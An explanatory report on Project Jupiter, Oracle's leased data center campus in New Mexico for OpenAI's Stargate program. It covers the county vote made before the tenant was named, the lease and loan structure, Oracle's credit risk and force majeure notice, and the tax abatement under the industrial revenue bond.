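# Project Jupiter: Oracle's New Mexico data center campus for OpenAI's Stargate

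## What is Project Jupiter, and what did Oracle confirm in January 2026?

Project Jupiter is a campus of four data centers with its own power plant, under construction at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers are STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets. Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company, will lease the finished buildings and fill them with computers for use by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The campus is part of Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese technology group SoftBank to build AI data centers across the United States. Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing*, reported in early November that the buildings already standing had no power. The power plant still lacked its air permit.

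A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. The largest, called "hyperscale" data centers, house thousands of servers that run day and night for big technology companies, as Mendoza-Moyers (2025) explained in *Austin-based company says it plans to spend $165 billion*. In an AI data center, most of the expensive machines are graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. AI companies use them to train models, by adjusting billions of numerical settings against huge amounts of text and images, and then to run the finished models when people ask them questions. Both jobs use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat that a cooling system has to remove, which is why there are local arguments about power and water.

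Developers usually give the size of such a campus in units of power. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) equated 600 MW with the demand of roughly 450,000 to 600,000 homes, so a gigawatt would supply 750,000 to a million. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, puts the planned power plant at Project Jupiter at 2.45 GW. At Fortune's rate, that is enough for about 1.8 to 2.5 million homes, in a county of 229,000 people. The comparison is only approximate because capacity measures maximum power rather than steady use.

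### The companies and the site

Stargate is more a shared name for several deals than a single company. Its partners announced it at the White House in January 2025, with a target of $500 billion and 10 GW, according to OpenAI (2025). *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* (Jackson, 2025) also lists the investment firm MGX among Stargate's leaders. SoftBank and OpenAI develop some of the sites together. Others, including Project Jupiter, fall under a July 2025 agreement between Oracle and OpenAI to develop up to 4.5 GW, which OpenAI valued at more than $300 billion over five years.

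BorderPlex, a firm from Austin, Texas, started the project at Santa Teresa. Its chairman, Lanham Napier, former head of the Texas technology company Rackspace, told county commissioners that BorderPlex invests in power and water to attract tenants, Mendoza-Moyers reported. STACK, from Colorado, builds the data centers. Oracle buys and runs the computers inside them and sells the computing to OpenAI.

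Sources differ somewhat on the landlord's side of the project. Deceleration's *Open AI, Oracle to Power Massive $165B ‘Project Jupiter’ Data Center Campus* describes Oracle as leasing from BorderPlex, but Oracle's fact sheet on its Stargate sites (2025) listed STACK and Orion Digital Infrastructure as its development partners, not BorderPlex. The governor's office initially described Orion's role as supplying power and cooling equipment.

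The site covers 1,400 acres just north of the Santa Teresa border crossing into Mexico, near the western side of El Paso, Texas. Industrial parks and a small airport are nearby, and New Mexico has been building a $150 million highway past the site to shorten the drive to El Paso. KVIA's *Project Jupiter water usage questions persist following tax incentive vote* described dirt trails, shrubs and dumped trash on the land. The rest of the county is Chihuahuan Desert. Bloomberg Law's *AI Data Centers Near Tax Break With $165 Billion of Phantom Debt* (2025) mentioned the county's chile farms and state university, and described it as about the last place to look for a technology hub.

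People in the neighboring city of Sunland Park have reasons to be wary of large projects. They lived for years beside a now-demolished ASARCO industrial plant across the Texas line that polluted the area. More recently, their water utility supplied homes with water containing unsafe levels of arsenic.

### From a $5 billion campus to a $165 billion one

The plan was much smaller when it first became public on February 25, 2025. The Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Governor announces partnership with BorderPlex Digital* (2025) described a "digital infrastructure campus" at Santa Teresa that would combine data centers with factories, logistics and water treatment and bring 1,000 jobs. El Paso Electric, the local utility, said it had agreements with BorderPlex to power the campus. Neither the name Project Jupiter nor any tenant appeared in the announcement.

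BorderPlex projected $5 billion of construction spending over ten years. As worded, that total includes purchases of $1.5 billion a year in computer equipment and $230 million a year in manufacturing equipment, but ten years of such purchases would come to more than $17 billion.

Over the next six months, the plan grew mostly out of public view. BorderPlex had held an option on 400 acres since January, and in June it signed a new one for 1,400. The county manager signed a confidentiality agreement with BorderPlex that took effect on May 28, and another with STACK at the end of July. Haussamen obtained both agreements (*County releases Project Jupiter NDAs as pressure mounts*, 2025). Several commissioners said they received no specifics before mid-August.

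On August 26 the commissioners discussed the project in public for the first time, considering a proposal for a $165 billion industrial revenue bond. Mendoza-Moyers noted that all the property in El Paso County was worth about $95 billion. Under an industrial revenue bond, the county takes title to a private project and leases it back so that the project avoids property tax. Chris Muirhead, the county's bond attorney, said that the county would neither spend nor owe the money, and that the figure reflected the capital investment the company expected to make. It therefore covers more than the $5 billion figure from February, and over thirty years instead of ten, so the difference does not mean that the plan grew thirty-three-fold.

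*BOCC approve inducement for $165 billion for AI data center* (Salas, 2025) reports that many opponents attended the meeting, some with signs reading "You can't drink data". Jose Ibarra, a Sunland Park resident, spoke in favor, saying that families split up when the area has no jobs. The commissioners voted 4–1 to go ahead.

The final vote came twenty-four days later, on September 19. KRWG's *Doña Ana County commissioners vote to move forward on IRB* (2025) reports that more than four hours of public comment preceded it. The result was again 4–1, with Vice-chair Susana Chaparro against.

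On September 23, four days after that vote, OpenAI listed Doña Ana County among five new Stargate sites, without naming a town or project. Local reporters immediately connected the site to Project Jupiter. Polk's *OpenAI, Oracle announce data center in Doña Ana County* discussed the "unnamed" site alongside the campus that commissioners had just approved, and Deceleration treated the announcement as confirmation that OpenAI and Oracle were behind the project. Neither company answered requests for comment.

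Oracle's fact sheet has the same date and is more specific. It is headed "Confidential – Oracle Internal", but a copy is on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman. The sheet does not use the words "Project Jupiter" or "tenant", but no other project fits the details it gives. It describes four buildings on 1,400 acres in Doña Ana County, with STACK as development partner, up to $165 billion of investment, and a bond that county commissioners had "just approved".

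### What the January post added

Oracle commented publicly under its own name on January 23, 2026, in *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico*, a post by senior vice president Josh Pitcock (2026). Pitcock wrote that Oracle was "proud to be the tenant" of Project Jupiter and would move in once construction was complete and install AI equipment there for "our customer, OpenAI". The campus would have four data center buildings.

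The post contains little more about who was involved than the fact sheet from four months earlier. In it, Oracle confirmed what anyone following the project already believed.

| | Oracle, September 23, 2025 | Pitcock, January 23, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's role | Opening the site with OpenAI | Tenant of Project Jupiter |
| Buildings | Four, on 1,400 acres | Four |
| Investment | Up to $165 billion over the project's life | No total given |
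| Construction jobs | More than 2,500 | About 4,000 |
| Permanent jobs | More than 1,500 on site | Up to 1,500 on site or in the county |
| Payments instead of property tax | $360 million | $360 million |
| Power | Gas turbines, off the public grid | Gas turbines, off the public grid |

The Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections* reported the January figure as a doubling, which it was compared with the 750 permanent jobs the developers had promised the county. But Oracle had already made a firmer written commitment in September, to "more than 1,500" jobs on site. The January figure was "up to 1,500" jobs on site or elsewhere in the county.

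Pitcock spent much of the rest of the post arguing for the campus. He expected construction to add about $384 million a year to the county's economy, and operation to add $113 million a year. He cited a state study's estimate of over $600 million in tax receipts for the state and county, and repeated earlier pledges of $50 million for local water systems and $6.9 million for community programs. He also wrote that the cooling system would need filling only once, and that Oracle would pay for the campus's energy so that none of the cost fell on other electricity customers. Part of the post was out of date within months because Oracle has since replaced the turbines in its plans with fuel cells.

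Pitcock did not give the lease length, rent, capacity in megawatts or opening date. He also did not use the word Stargate, so the project's link to Stargate is based on OpenAI's September announcement.

### A vote before the tenant had a name

Commissioners granted a thirty-year tax exemption before anyone publicly confirmed who would occupy the buildings. At least one of them did not know who it would be. Gloria Gameros, who supported the project, said about nine days before the vote that she could not name the end user, according to *Why are government agencies signing Project Jupiter NDAs* (Haussamen, 2025). Haussamen was inclined to support the project if the developers put their promises in writing, and he disclosed that his spouse, state Representative Sarah Silva, had taken part in negotiations over it.

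The secrecy had ordinary commercial reasons. Manuel Sanchez, a commissioner who had served on the boards of two development bodies, said many companies ask for anonymity while they negotiate. The attorney for the local water utility, which had also signed a confidentiality agreement, thought STACK wanted to protect the names of possible tenants. County staff deliberately withheld confidential material from the commissioners because they assumed anything a commissioner saw would become a public record, and because they wanted to keep negotiating separate from policymaking.

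The public had a fair idea of the tenant anyway. On the eve of the vote, Haussamen (2025), in *County commissioners should delay Project Jupiter votes*, relayed the view of the news organization El Paso Matters that Oracle was the most likely tenant. The circumstantial evidence was good. OpenAI had just signed a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* had mentioned New Mexico as one of five states where the two companies were looking to build.

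Confirming the tenant's name would probably not have changed the written commitments. Muirhead said that the county could undo the deal if the developers failed to keep their promises, and that holds whoever rents the buildings. But a confirmed name would have helped commissioners judge whether the investment was real. Most of the $165 billion is for computer equipment, and BorderPlex is not one of the few companies in the world that could fill a campus of this size.

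It would also have helped them judge the threat that the companies would leave. The county had released drafts of the agreements, some with blank pages, four days before the vote. Sunland Park, the League of Women Voters of Southern New Mexico and others asked for more time to read them. Cari Neill, the county attorney, replied that a delay was "the same as voting 'no'" because the companies would go elsewhere. STACK said that it was still selecting a site. Haussamen doubted that a week or two would drive the developers away, given what they had already spent on land options and lobbyists.

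OpenAI's announcement supports both sides a little. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, so there were rival sites. But OpenAI named the county four days after the county's vote, so it had very likely settled on the site beforehand. A commissioner who knew that might have risked asking for the extra week.

The developers tried to win residents over. Napier said his group held five community meetings between the two votes and telephoned 120,000 residents, and that 83 percent of those who answered were in favor. He did not explain the method. Chaparro, who received two of the calls, said the message came down to whether she would support more jobs, and that anyone would say yes to that. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026) in June, Micaela Lara Cadena, a state representative from Las Cruces, was still objecting that the county had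 voted on a $165 billion proposal less than a month after the public learned of it.

### Main events to December 2026

- January 2025: OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate.
- February 25, 2025: New Mexico's governor announces a BorderPlex campus at Santa Teresa.
- August 26, 2025: County commissioners vote 4–1 to advance the $165 billion bond proposal.
- September 19, 2025: Commissioners give final approval, again 4–1, and construction begins that month.
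- September 23, 2025: OpenAI names Doña Ana County as a Stargate site.
- December 2025: The county releases the final agreements, by then far longer than the drafts, according to *Final Project Jupiter agreements grew exponentially* (2025).
- January 23, 2026: Oracle confirms that it is the tenant.
- February 2026: The New Mexico Environmental Law Center sues over a closed-door session that commissioners held in September, as Bowling (2026) reported in *Court filing appears to contradict Project Jupiter’s promised job figures*.
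- June 3, 2026: Oracle says it has applied to use fuel cells in place of turbines, according to Lopez (2026), in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*.
- July 17, 2026: D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, gives October 19 as the hearing date.
- July 28, 2026: Oracle reports $39.9 million in state and county taxes for January to May, in *Project Jupiter Will Bring More Than $4.7 Billion to New Mexico* (2026).
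- July 31, 2026: The hearing moves up to September 14, according to Bowling (2026), in *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*.
- August 23, 2026: The state Supreme Court halts the permit process, as Davis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*.
- September 17, 2026: The court unanimously lifts its stay, according to Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.
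- October 19, 2026: Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, reports that work on the power plant has not started.
- November 5, 2026: Gentin reports that the state and the developers have asked to delay the permit hearing.

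## How do the lease, the bank loan and OpenAI's contract fit together, and who carries the risk?

Banks lend to companies that STACK and its owner, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, set up for Project Jupiter. Those companies put up the buildings and rent them to Oracle, which buys the chips that go inside and sells the computing to OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays rent to the project companies, and they use the rent to repay the banks. Oracle carries most of the risk, because it owes rent whether or not OpenAI pays and, by most accounts, whether or not the campus has electricity.

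Oracle and Blue Owl have not published the lease. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters in September 2026, after Oracle sent its landlord a legal notice about delays.

### The landlord and the lease

Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* gives an 18-year lease term and lists BorderPlex as Oracle's lessor. Other evidence suggests that the lessor is STACK. *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* (2025), a Bloomberg News story published by Accounting Today, described BorderPlex as facilitating the development and noted that STACK typically leases its finished data centers to technology companies. *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reported that Oracle addressed its September notice to a Blue Owl unit and that Blue Owl receives Oracle's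 rent.

The landlord is almost certainly STACK, acting for Blue Owl. BorderPlex may own a share of the company that signed the lease, or may have negotiated an early version of the lease. Either would explain Cleanview's entry. The county's lease to the developers exists only to secure the tax exemption.

Oracle's rent rises when the campus is completed. Reuters' source said that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity (its own money, not borrowed) in the project. During development, the rent gives Blue Owl a 9 percent yield on that equity, or about $270 million a year. After completion, the yield should be around 11 percent, or about $330 million a year.

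Oracle is also responsible for the cost of the debt, which is probably the larger part. Each percentage point of interest on the full $18 billion loan is $180 million a year. At an illustrative rate of 6 percent, interest would be about $1.1 billion a year, more than three times Blue Owl's return.

Two other terms matter more than the rent. Oracle must secure power for the site and cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances, Reuters' source said. *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has "Hell-or-High-Water" Terms* (Mark, 2026), a blog post relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, uses the trade's name for a lease in which the tenant must pay whatever happens to the property, even if the property is useless to it. Lenders like these leases because the income doesn't depend on how the building performs.

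Economía Digital's *Oracle tendrá que pagar por un centro de datos sin electricidad* (2026), a Spanish business report, states that Oracle must bear the costs of an idle campus for three years, which may not match the other accounts. They agree if three years is how long the development stage can last before full rent begins. But if it is a cap on what Oracle owes for a campus that never gets power, Blue Owl and the banks carry much more risk than the phrase "hell or high water" suggests.

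The companies have not announced the rent in dollars, when the higher rent begins, or whether Oracle may sublet the buildings. The right to sublet would matter a great deal if OpenAI needed less computing.

### The $18 billion loan

The banks made their loan as project finance, in which the developer sets up a separate company just to own the project, and that company borrows the money. If the project fails, the lenders can take the buildings but usually have little or no claim on anything else the parent company owns or earns, so they want to know exactly where the project's income will come from.

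At Santa Teresa, the money to repay the loan will come from Oracle's rent. The buildings alone are poor security for $18 billion because empty data centers in the desert have few other uses. Eighteen years of rent from Oracle, a large company with an investment-grade credit rating, is much better security. Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's commitment to lease the campus helped the developers get the loan.

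The loan became public on November 7, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks were involved, with four as administrative agents: Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group. The four had brought in the other banks and planned to sell the debt to more investors. Banks normally do this with large loans because they earn fees for arranging them and would rather not keep so much money tied up with one tenant.

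Blue Owl supplies equity alongside the banks' loans. Sun (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that the firm pioneered this kind of financing for technology companies' data centers. Typically, lenders put up 80 percent of the money and investors 20 percent, the investor and the developer own the site, and Oracle signs a long lease. Project Jupiter appears to have a thinner equity cushion. With $18 billion of debt and $3 billion from Blue Owl, equity is about 14 percent of the total, though other investors may also have contributed.

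Blue Owl has been pickier about Oracle's projects since then. In December 2025 it walked away from talks over a planned Oracle data center in Michigan. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025), Blue Owl worried about delays and disliked the lease and debt terms. An Oracle representative said instead, in w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall*, that the Michigan developer, Related Digital, had picked the best equity partner from a competitive group, and "in this instance" it was not Blue Owl. Either way, Blue Owl stayed in the New Mexico project. Stanciuc (2026), in *Blue Owl's Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan*, reported in July 2026 that STACK was seeking to borrow about $5.9 billion more, months after a $2.1 billion deal.

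Banks have struggled to sell on the Jupiter loan. By September 18, 2026, members of the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, were privately quoting the debt at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Healthy loans trade close to their full value. At those prices the whole loan was worth about $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. Sales had stalled, so the banks had to keep more Oracle-related debt than they had planned, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relayed the *Financial Times*.

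The discount has two explanations, and both probably contribute. 钛媒体 put local opposition in its headline, while 高 emphasized Oracle's continued borrowing and weaker credit. The quotes came six days before news of Oracle's notice, so the notice did not cause them, but by then the gas pipeline and the air permit were in trouble and S&P had cut Oracle's rating. A price of 90 cents means that buyers want a higher return for the risk than the banks agreed to in 2025, not that they expect to lose a tenth of their money.

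### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

Oracle's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers several sites, and TMTPost (钛媒体) called the New Mexico campus the core of the agreement. OpenAI is buying computing as a service and neither rents the buildings nor owns the chips, so Oracle bears the first losses if the chips sit idle or go out of date.

The agreement is worth $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, which averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Actual payments will vary from year to year because the sites open at different times. At the average rate, a campus of around 2 GW would bring Oracle roughly $27 billion a year. This is far more than the rent could plausibly be, since most of OpenAI's money has to cover chips and energy.

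Oracle has leased the buildings for 18 years, but OpenAI's reported commitment lasts five. Oracle therefore carries the risk that OpenAI won't renew and that nobody else will want the space for the other 13 years. STACK and the banks are exposed to that risk only if Oracle stops paying.

OpenAI does not yet earn enough to pay what it has promised. In an internal presentation from July 2026, OpenAI forecast revenue of $36 billion for 2026, according to 高, well below the Oracle contract's average of $60 billion a year. In the same presentation, it forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 but expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 through 2030. If the revenue forecast comes true, OpenAI can easily afford the Oracle contract by the end of the decade. Until then, investors and lenders have to cover the shortfall.

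### What Oracle owes

Oracle is not nearly as rich as its main rivals in cloud computing, and it has committed itself to a very large expansion. Its "remaining performance obligations", the revenue from signed contracts for work it has not yet delivered, reached $664 billion in the quarter it reported in September 2026. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis of Oracle's finances, estimated OpenAI's share at about 45 percent, which is very close to the $300 billion value of the July 2025 agreement.

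The figure for Oracle's spending for the quarter comes from *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments.

| Measure | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted future revenue | $664 billion | Autumn 2026 | Dubitsky |
| Debt | $135 billion | Autumn 2026 | Dubitsky |
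| Commitments to lease property and buy equipment | $300 billion | Autumn 2026 | Dubitsky |
| Lease commitments alone | $248 billion | End of 2025 | w.media |
| Capital spending | $28.5 billion, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier | Latest quarter | Wheatley |
| Free cash flow | Minus $5 billion | Latest quarter | Wheatley |

Oracle's lease commitments rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in only a few months. Companies sign such leases before the buildings exist, and the rent stays off the balance sheet until the lease begins. Peck compared this to signing a lease on a vacation home that a contractor promises to finish by 2030. An investor who looks only at Oracle's $135 billion of debt will miss more than half of what the company has promised to pay.

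The rating agency S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026, saying that investment in AI infrastructure had increased its credit risk, but kept a stable outlook, according to *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至“BBB-”，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating. Anything below it is "junk", debt with a substantial risk of default. Bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026).

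S&P gave two main reasons for the downgrade, according to 董's Wallstreetcn article *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. It had raised its forecast of Oracle's yearly capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion by 2027, while the matching revenue was still years away. It also named OpenAI as a key credit risk because OpenAI then made up about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue.

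Some critics think S&P rated Oracle too generously. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepted that rating agencies may give a company time to prove its business model, but argued that the numbers also have to make sense. Dubitsky would rate Oracle six notches lower. Dubitsky calculates that Oracle's debts are 9.3 times its yearly earnings, while an investment-grade company's should be near 3 times. Results like this depend heavily on whether one treats future rent as debt. Counting all of the rent but none of the revenue that the rented buildings should bring in makes almost any expanding company look insolvent. But Dubitsky's statement that "OpenAI is essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating" is fair, because banks lent $18 billion against Oracle's promise to pay that they would have hesitated to lend against OpenAI's.

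### If the campus opens late

Oracle is already preparing for a possible delay. On September 24, 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, citing possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a party from a contractual obligation when events outside its control interfere. Wheatley explained that Oracle wants to be able to delay payments if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, and is not trying to leave the project.

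According to Reuters' source, Oracle would pay the lower, development-stage rent for longer. The higher rent would start later but still run for its full planned length, so Blue Owl would get the same payments at a later date. On the yields given above, the difference between the two rents for Blue Owl's stake is about $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. This is small for Oracle, which spent more than $300 million a day on capital projects last quarter. The difference could be much larger if the higher rent also has to start paying down the bank loan itself, but the reported yields don't show whether it does.

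It is unclear whether the notice would hold up in a dispute. Oracle is responsible for getting power under the contract, so it would presumably have to argue that state officials' decisions were beyond its control. Peck noted that the state land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans over the summer. Blue Owl said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments. Oracle said the two sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

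Oracle's larger loss from a delay would be income, because it cannot count its contracted revenue as earned until it delivers the computing. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told *Barron's* that investors feared a longer wait for some of that revenue, and called Oracle's cash position the "most tenuous" of the big cloud companies. At the average rate in the OpenAI contract, each gigawatt that opens a month late delays about $1.1 billion of revenue. Oracle can limit its losses by waiting to buy chips, the most expensive part of the site, or by installing them elsewhere.

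OpenAI would lose computing capacity it had planned on but presumably would not pay for what it did not receive. The banks would keep collecting interest at Oracle's expense, though they would have even more trouble selling a loan on a campus without power. The developers have claimed that delay costs $325 million a month.

Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent that day in response to the notice, and Peck reported that they were down 30 percent for the year. Oracle bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, although rising interest rates also lower the price of such long bonds. The reaction spread briefly to debt on other data centers with Oracle as the tenant. RBC Capital Markets read the notice as a sign that Oracle now saw enough risk to want legal protection. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, was more sympathetic, saying that nobody wants to pay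 rent on a project that does not exist yet and earns nothing. Peck saw some reassurance for bondholders in this, because Oracle may have some room to slow its payments when a project runs late.

Oracle said on the day of the report that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule." The previous December, Bloomberg had reported that Oracle had moved some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), thought Project Jupiter was likely one of them. Oracle replied, in a statement carried by American Bazaar, that there had been no delays to "any sites required to meet our contractual commitments". That wording leaves room for a site to fall behind an earlier plan without breaching a contract. A company can also send a force majeure notice as a precaution while it still expects to finish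 on time. The precaution looks sensible here, because Gentin reported in October that the permit proceeding faced another delay in the same week that Oracle executives flew in to give a construction update.

### If OpenAI buys less

In this case Oracle would still have the buildings and chips, and owe the rent, without the customer. According to 董, S&P reasoned that if OpenAI got into serious trouble, Oracle would have a large amount of idle capacity and no matching revenue to cover running costs and the falling value of the equipment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a better position because they have more cash and could use spare capacity for their own huge computing needs, though S&P accepted that an OpenAI collapse would hurt even them.

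There were already signs of doubt about OpenAI in July. 董 wrote that SoftBank had tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares but had to settle for $6 billion because lenders could not agree on what the shares were worth. OpenAI had also reportedly put off its stock market listing to 2027, so its shares would have no public price until then.

Oracle has mostly responded in public to concerns about delays, not about its dependence on one customer. Its best answer on dependence is that computing is scarce and other buyers would take the space. Wallstreetcn, the site that published 高's article, reported from Oracle's September earnings call that the company had delivered 850 MW of capacity in one quarter and that customers were renewing contracts for graphics processors at a 20 percent premium. If customers are still paying that premium when OpenAI's five-year term ends, Oracle could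 lose OpenAI and do fine. OpenAI's share of contracted revenue has also fallen from about half in July to around 45 percent because Oracle signed other contracts.

This answer works well if OpenAI alone runs into trouble, for example because customers move to a competitor. The competitor would then need more computing power, which Oracle could sell it. The answer works much less well if OpenAI cuts back because overall demand for AI is disappointing. Other AI companies would be cutting back too, and Oracle would need a tenant for one of the largest data center campuses in the country when many other data centers were also available.

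Blue Owl and the banks would not lose anything immediately in either case, because the lease's "hell-or-high-water" terms would still require Oracle to pay the rent. Their risk would increase if Oracle's creditworthiness declined as a result.

### If Oracle's credit weakens

The banks have already taken a paper loss, as the discount on their $18 billion loan shows. The loan pays only for construction, so Oracle has to find the money for the computers itself. Another downgrade would cut Oracle's credit rating to junk. Some pension funds, insurers and other institutions are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so they would have to sell their Oracle bonds, and Oracle would pay more to borrow just when it needs money for chips.

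A weaker rating can also mean that Oracle has to post collateral. Stan (2026), in *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*, reported in July that Oracle might have to post $7 billion to guarantee the power supply of another data center, in Wisconsin. A regulator there was standing by the demand as S&P cut Oracle's rating. Project Jupiter will have its own power plant, so it does not face the same demand, but any money Oracle sets aside for Wisconsin is not available for New Mexico.

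By mid-November, investors were considerably more worried about Oracle's debt than S&P was. S&P's stable outlook meant that it did not expect to cut the rating again soon. But the price of a credit default swap, a kind of insurance against a company failing to pay its debts, had reached about 300 basis points for Oracle on November 12, Dubitsky wrote, or about $3 a year to insure $100 of debt. A year earlier, it was under 60 basis points. Swap prices can overstate the risk of default, because investors also buy these contracts to hedge or bet against AI spending as a whole.

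Some analysts think investors have worried too much about Oracle. In December 2025, when the shares had fallen 45 percent from their peak, Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI called the timing of Oracle's data centers "almost irrelevant" to the company's value, in remarks that Sun quoted. Materne was talking about shares, whose owners gain if the expansion succeeds. Lenders get back only the loan and interest, however well OpenAI does, so they have good reason to care more about what could go wrong.

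If Oracle stopped paying rent, Blue Owl would lose its $3 billion before the banks lost anything, but that cushion of about 14 percent would not protect the banks for long. They could take over the campus and look for another tenant, but a new tenant would want electricity, which the lease had made Oracle responsible for providing.

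## What does the $165 billion measure, and what did the county give in return?

The $165 billion is the developers' estimate of what companies will spend on the campus over thirty years, mostly on computers. Doña Ana County put in none of that money, but it exempted the project from property tax for up to thirty years and gave it a refund of some of the sales tax on construction. In return, the developers agreed to pay $12 million a year, about 5 percent of the ordinary tax on the land and buildings.

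### How the bond works

On paper, an industrial revenue bond is a loan that a county arranges for a company. At Santa Teresa, the developers are on both sides of the loan. It works as follows:

1. The developers buy the land and transfer the title to the county.
2. The county issues bonds to pay for the campus. A parent or affiliate of the developers' companies buys them, so no outside investor takes part.
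3. The county leases the campus back to the developers' companies. Their rent covers the payments on the bonds, so the money returns to the affiliate that bought them.
4. While the county holds the title, the campus is exempt from property tax. The companies can also buy equipment for it free of state sales levies, as Accounting Today reported.
5. When the bonds mature, after thirty years at most, the companies take back the title.

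The county owes nothing on the bonds because they can be repaid only from the rent. If the project failed, the affiliate would have a claim only on the developers' own companies. STACK Infrastructure's leaflet for residents, *Project Jupiter Partnership*, promises that the county carries "no debt or financial risk". The county carries no debt, but it does carry financial risk because it is relying on thirty years of payments from companies that exist only for this project.

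The method is common in New Mexico, though Project Jupiter is unusual in its size. Accounting Today cited a law firm's 2018 report that counted more than 100 series of these bonds since the 1980s, for companies including Meta, Intel and Walmart.

### What makes up the $165 billion

Muirhead told Accounting Today that the company behind the bond application calculated the $165 billion figure. The New Mexico Legislature's *Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to state legislators, divides it into $21 billion of real estate and $144 billion of furniture, fixtures and equipment, which at a data center means mainly computers. The county's August 2025 resolution divided the same total into bonds of $15 billion for the power plant and its batteries, $25 billion for the data center buildings and $125 billion to equip them. The two breakdowns are consistent if about $19 billion of the power plant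 and buildings counts as equipment, such as generators and cooling machinery.

The developers expect to spend about $50 billion in the first five years. The other $115 billion would come over the next twenty-five, when the buildings should already be standing, so most of it has to be for replacing equipment. AI chips go out of date quickly. Newer ones do more work with the same electricity, so an operator with a fixed power supply has a strong reason to replace old chips even if they still run.

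Subtracting $21 billion of real estate from the first $50 billion leaves $29 billion for the first set of equipment. Buying that set five times, once every six years, would cost $145 billion, almost exactly the equipment figure in the state's breakdown. This is a rough calculation, and the developers may have reached their total some other way. The research group Epoch AI estimates a higher cost for the campus, $66.3 billion, which would mean fewer replacements within the same total. Either way, much of the $165 billion is a guess at what companies will pay for computers in the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s.

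The $165 billion is also a ceiling, since the county authorized bonds of "up to" that amount. The developers had good reason to ask for a high limit, because equipment gets the tax exemption only if the bonds cover it. If they spend less, the bonds will be smaller. The campus will never contain $165 billion of property at one time, because each set of computers replaces the last, so the popular comparison with the value of all property in El Paso County is rather misleading.

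### The property tax the county gave up

The state's presentation to legislators contains enough figures to estimate the exemption's value. It lists 1,200 bare acres at $4,025 each, or about $4.8 million, which bring in $55,427 a year in property tax, about 1.15 percent of their value. At that rate, $21 billion of real estate would bring in about $241 million a year. The agreed $12 million is 5 percent of that, which explains the presentation's label "95% abatement."

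The next table applies the tax rates for the bare land to the finished real estate. The last column shows the split in the leases that commissioners authorized in September 2025.

| Recipient | Tax on the bare land | Same rates on $21 billion | Agreed yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| County government | $18,145 | $78.9 million | $10.8 million |
| Gadsden schools | $25,531 | $111.0 million | $820,456 |
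| Las Cruces schools | None | None | $240,018 |
| Hatch Valley schools | None | None | $146,276 |
| Colleges and hospital | $3,044 | $13.2 million | None |
| Other | $8,707 | $37.9 million | None |
| Total | $55,427 | $241.0 million | $12.0 million |

The county government negotiated the deal and gets 90 percent of the payment. The Gadsden school district, which includes Santa Teresa, collects nearly half of the ordinary tax on the land but gets 7 percent of the payment. Its loss is smaller than it looks in the table, because New Mexico pays most of its schools' running costs from state funds, and local property tax matters more for school buildings.

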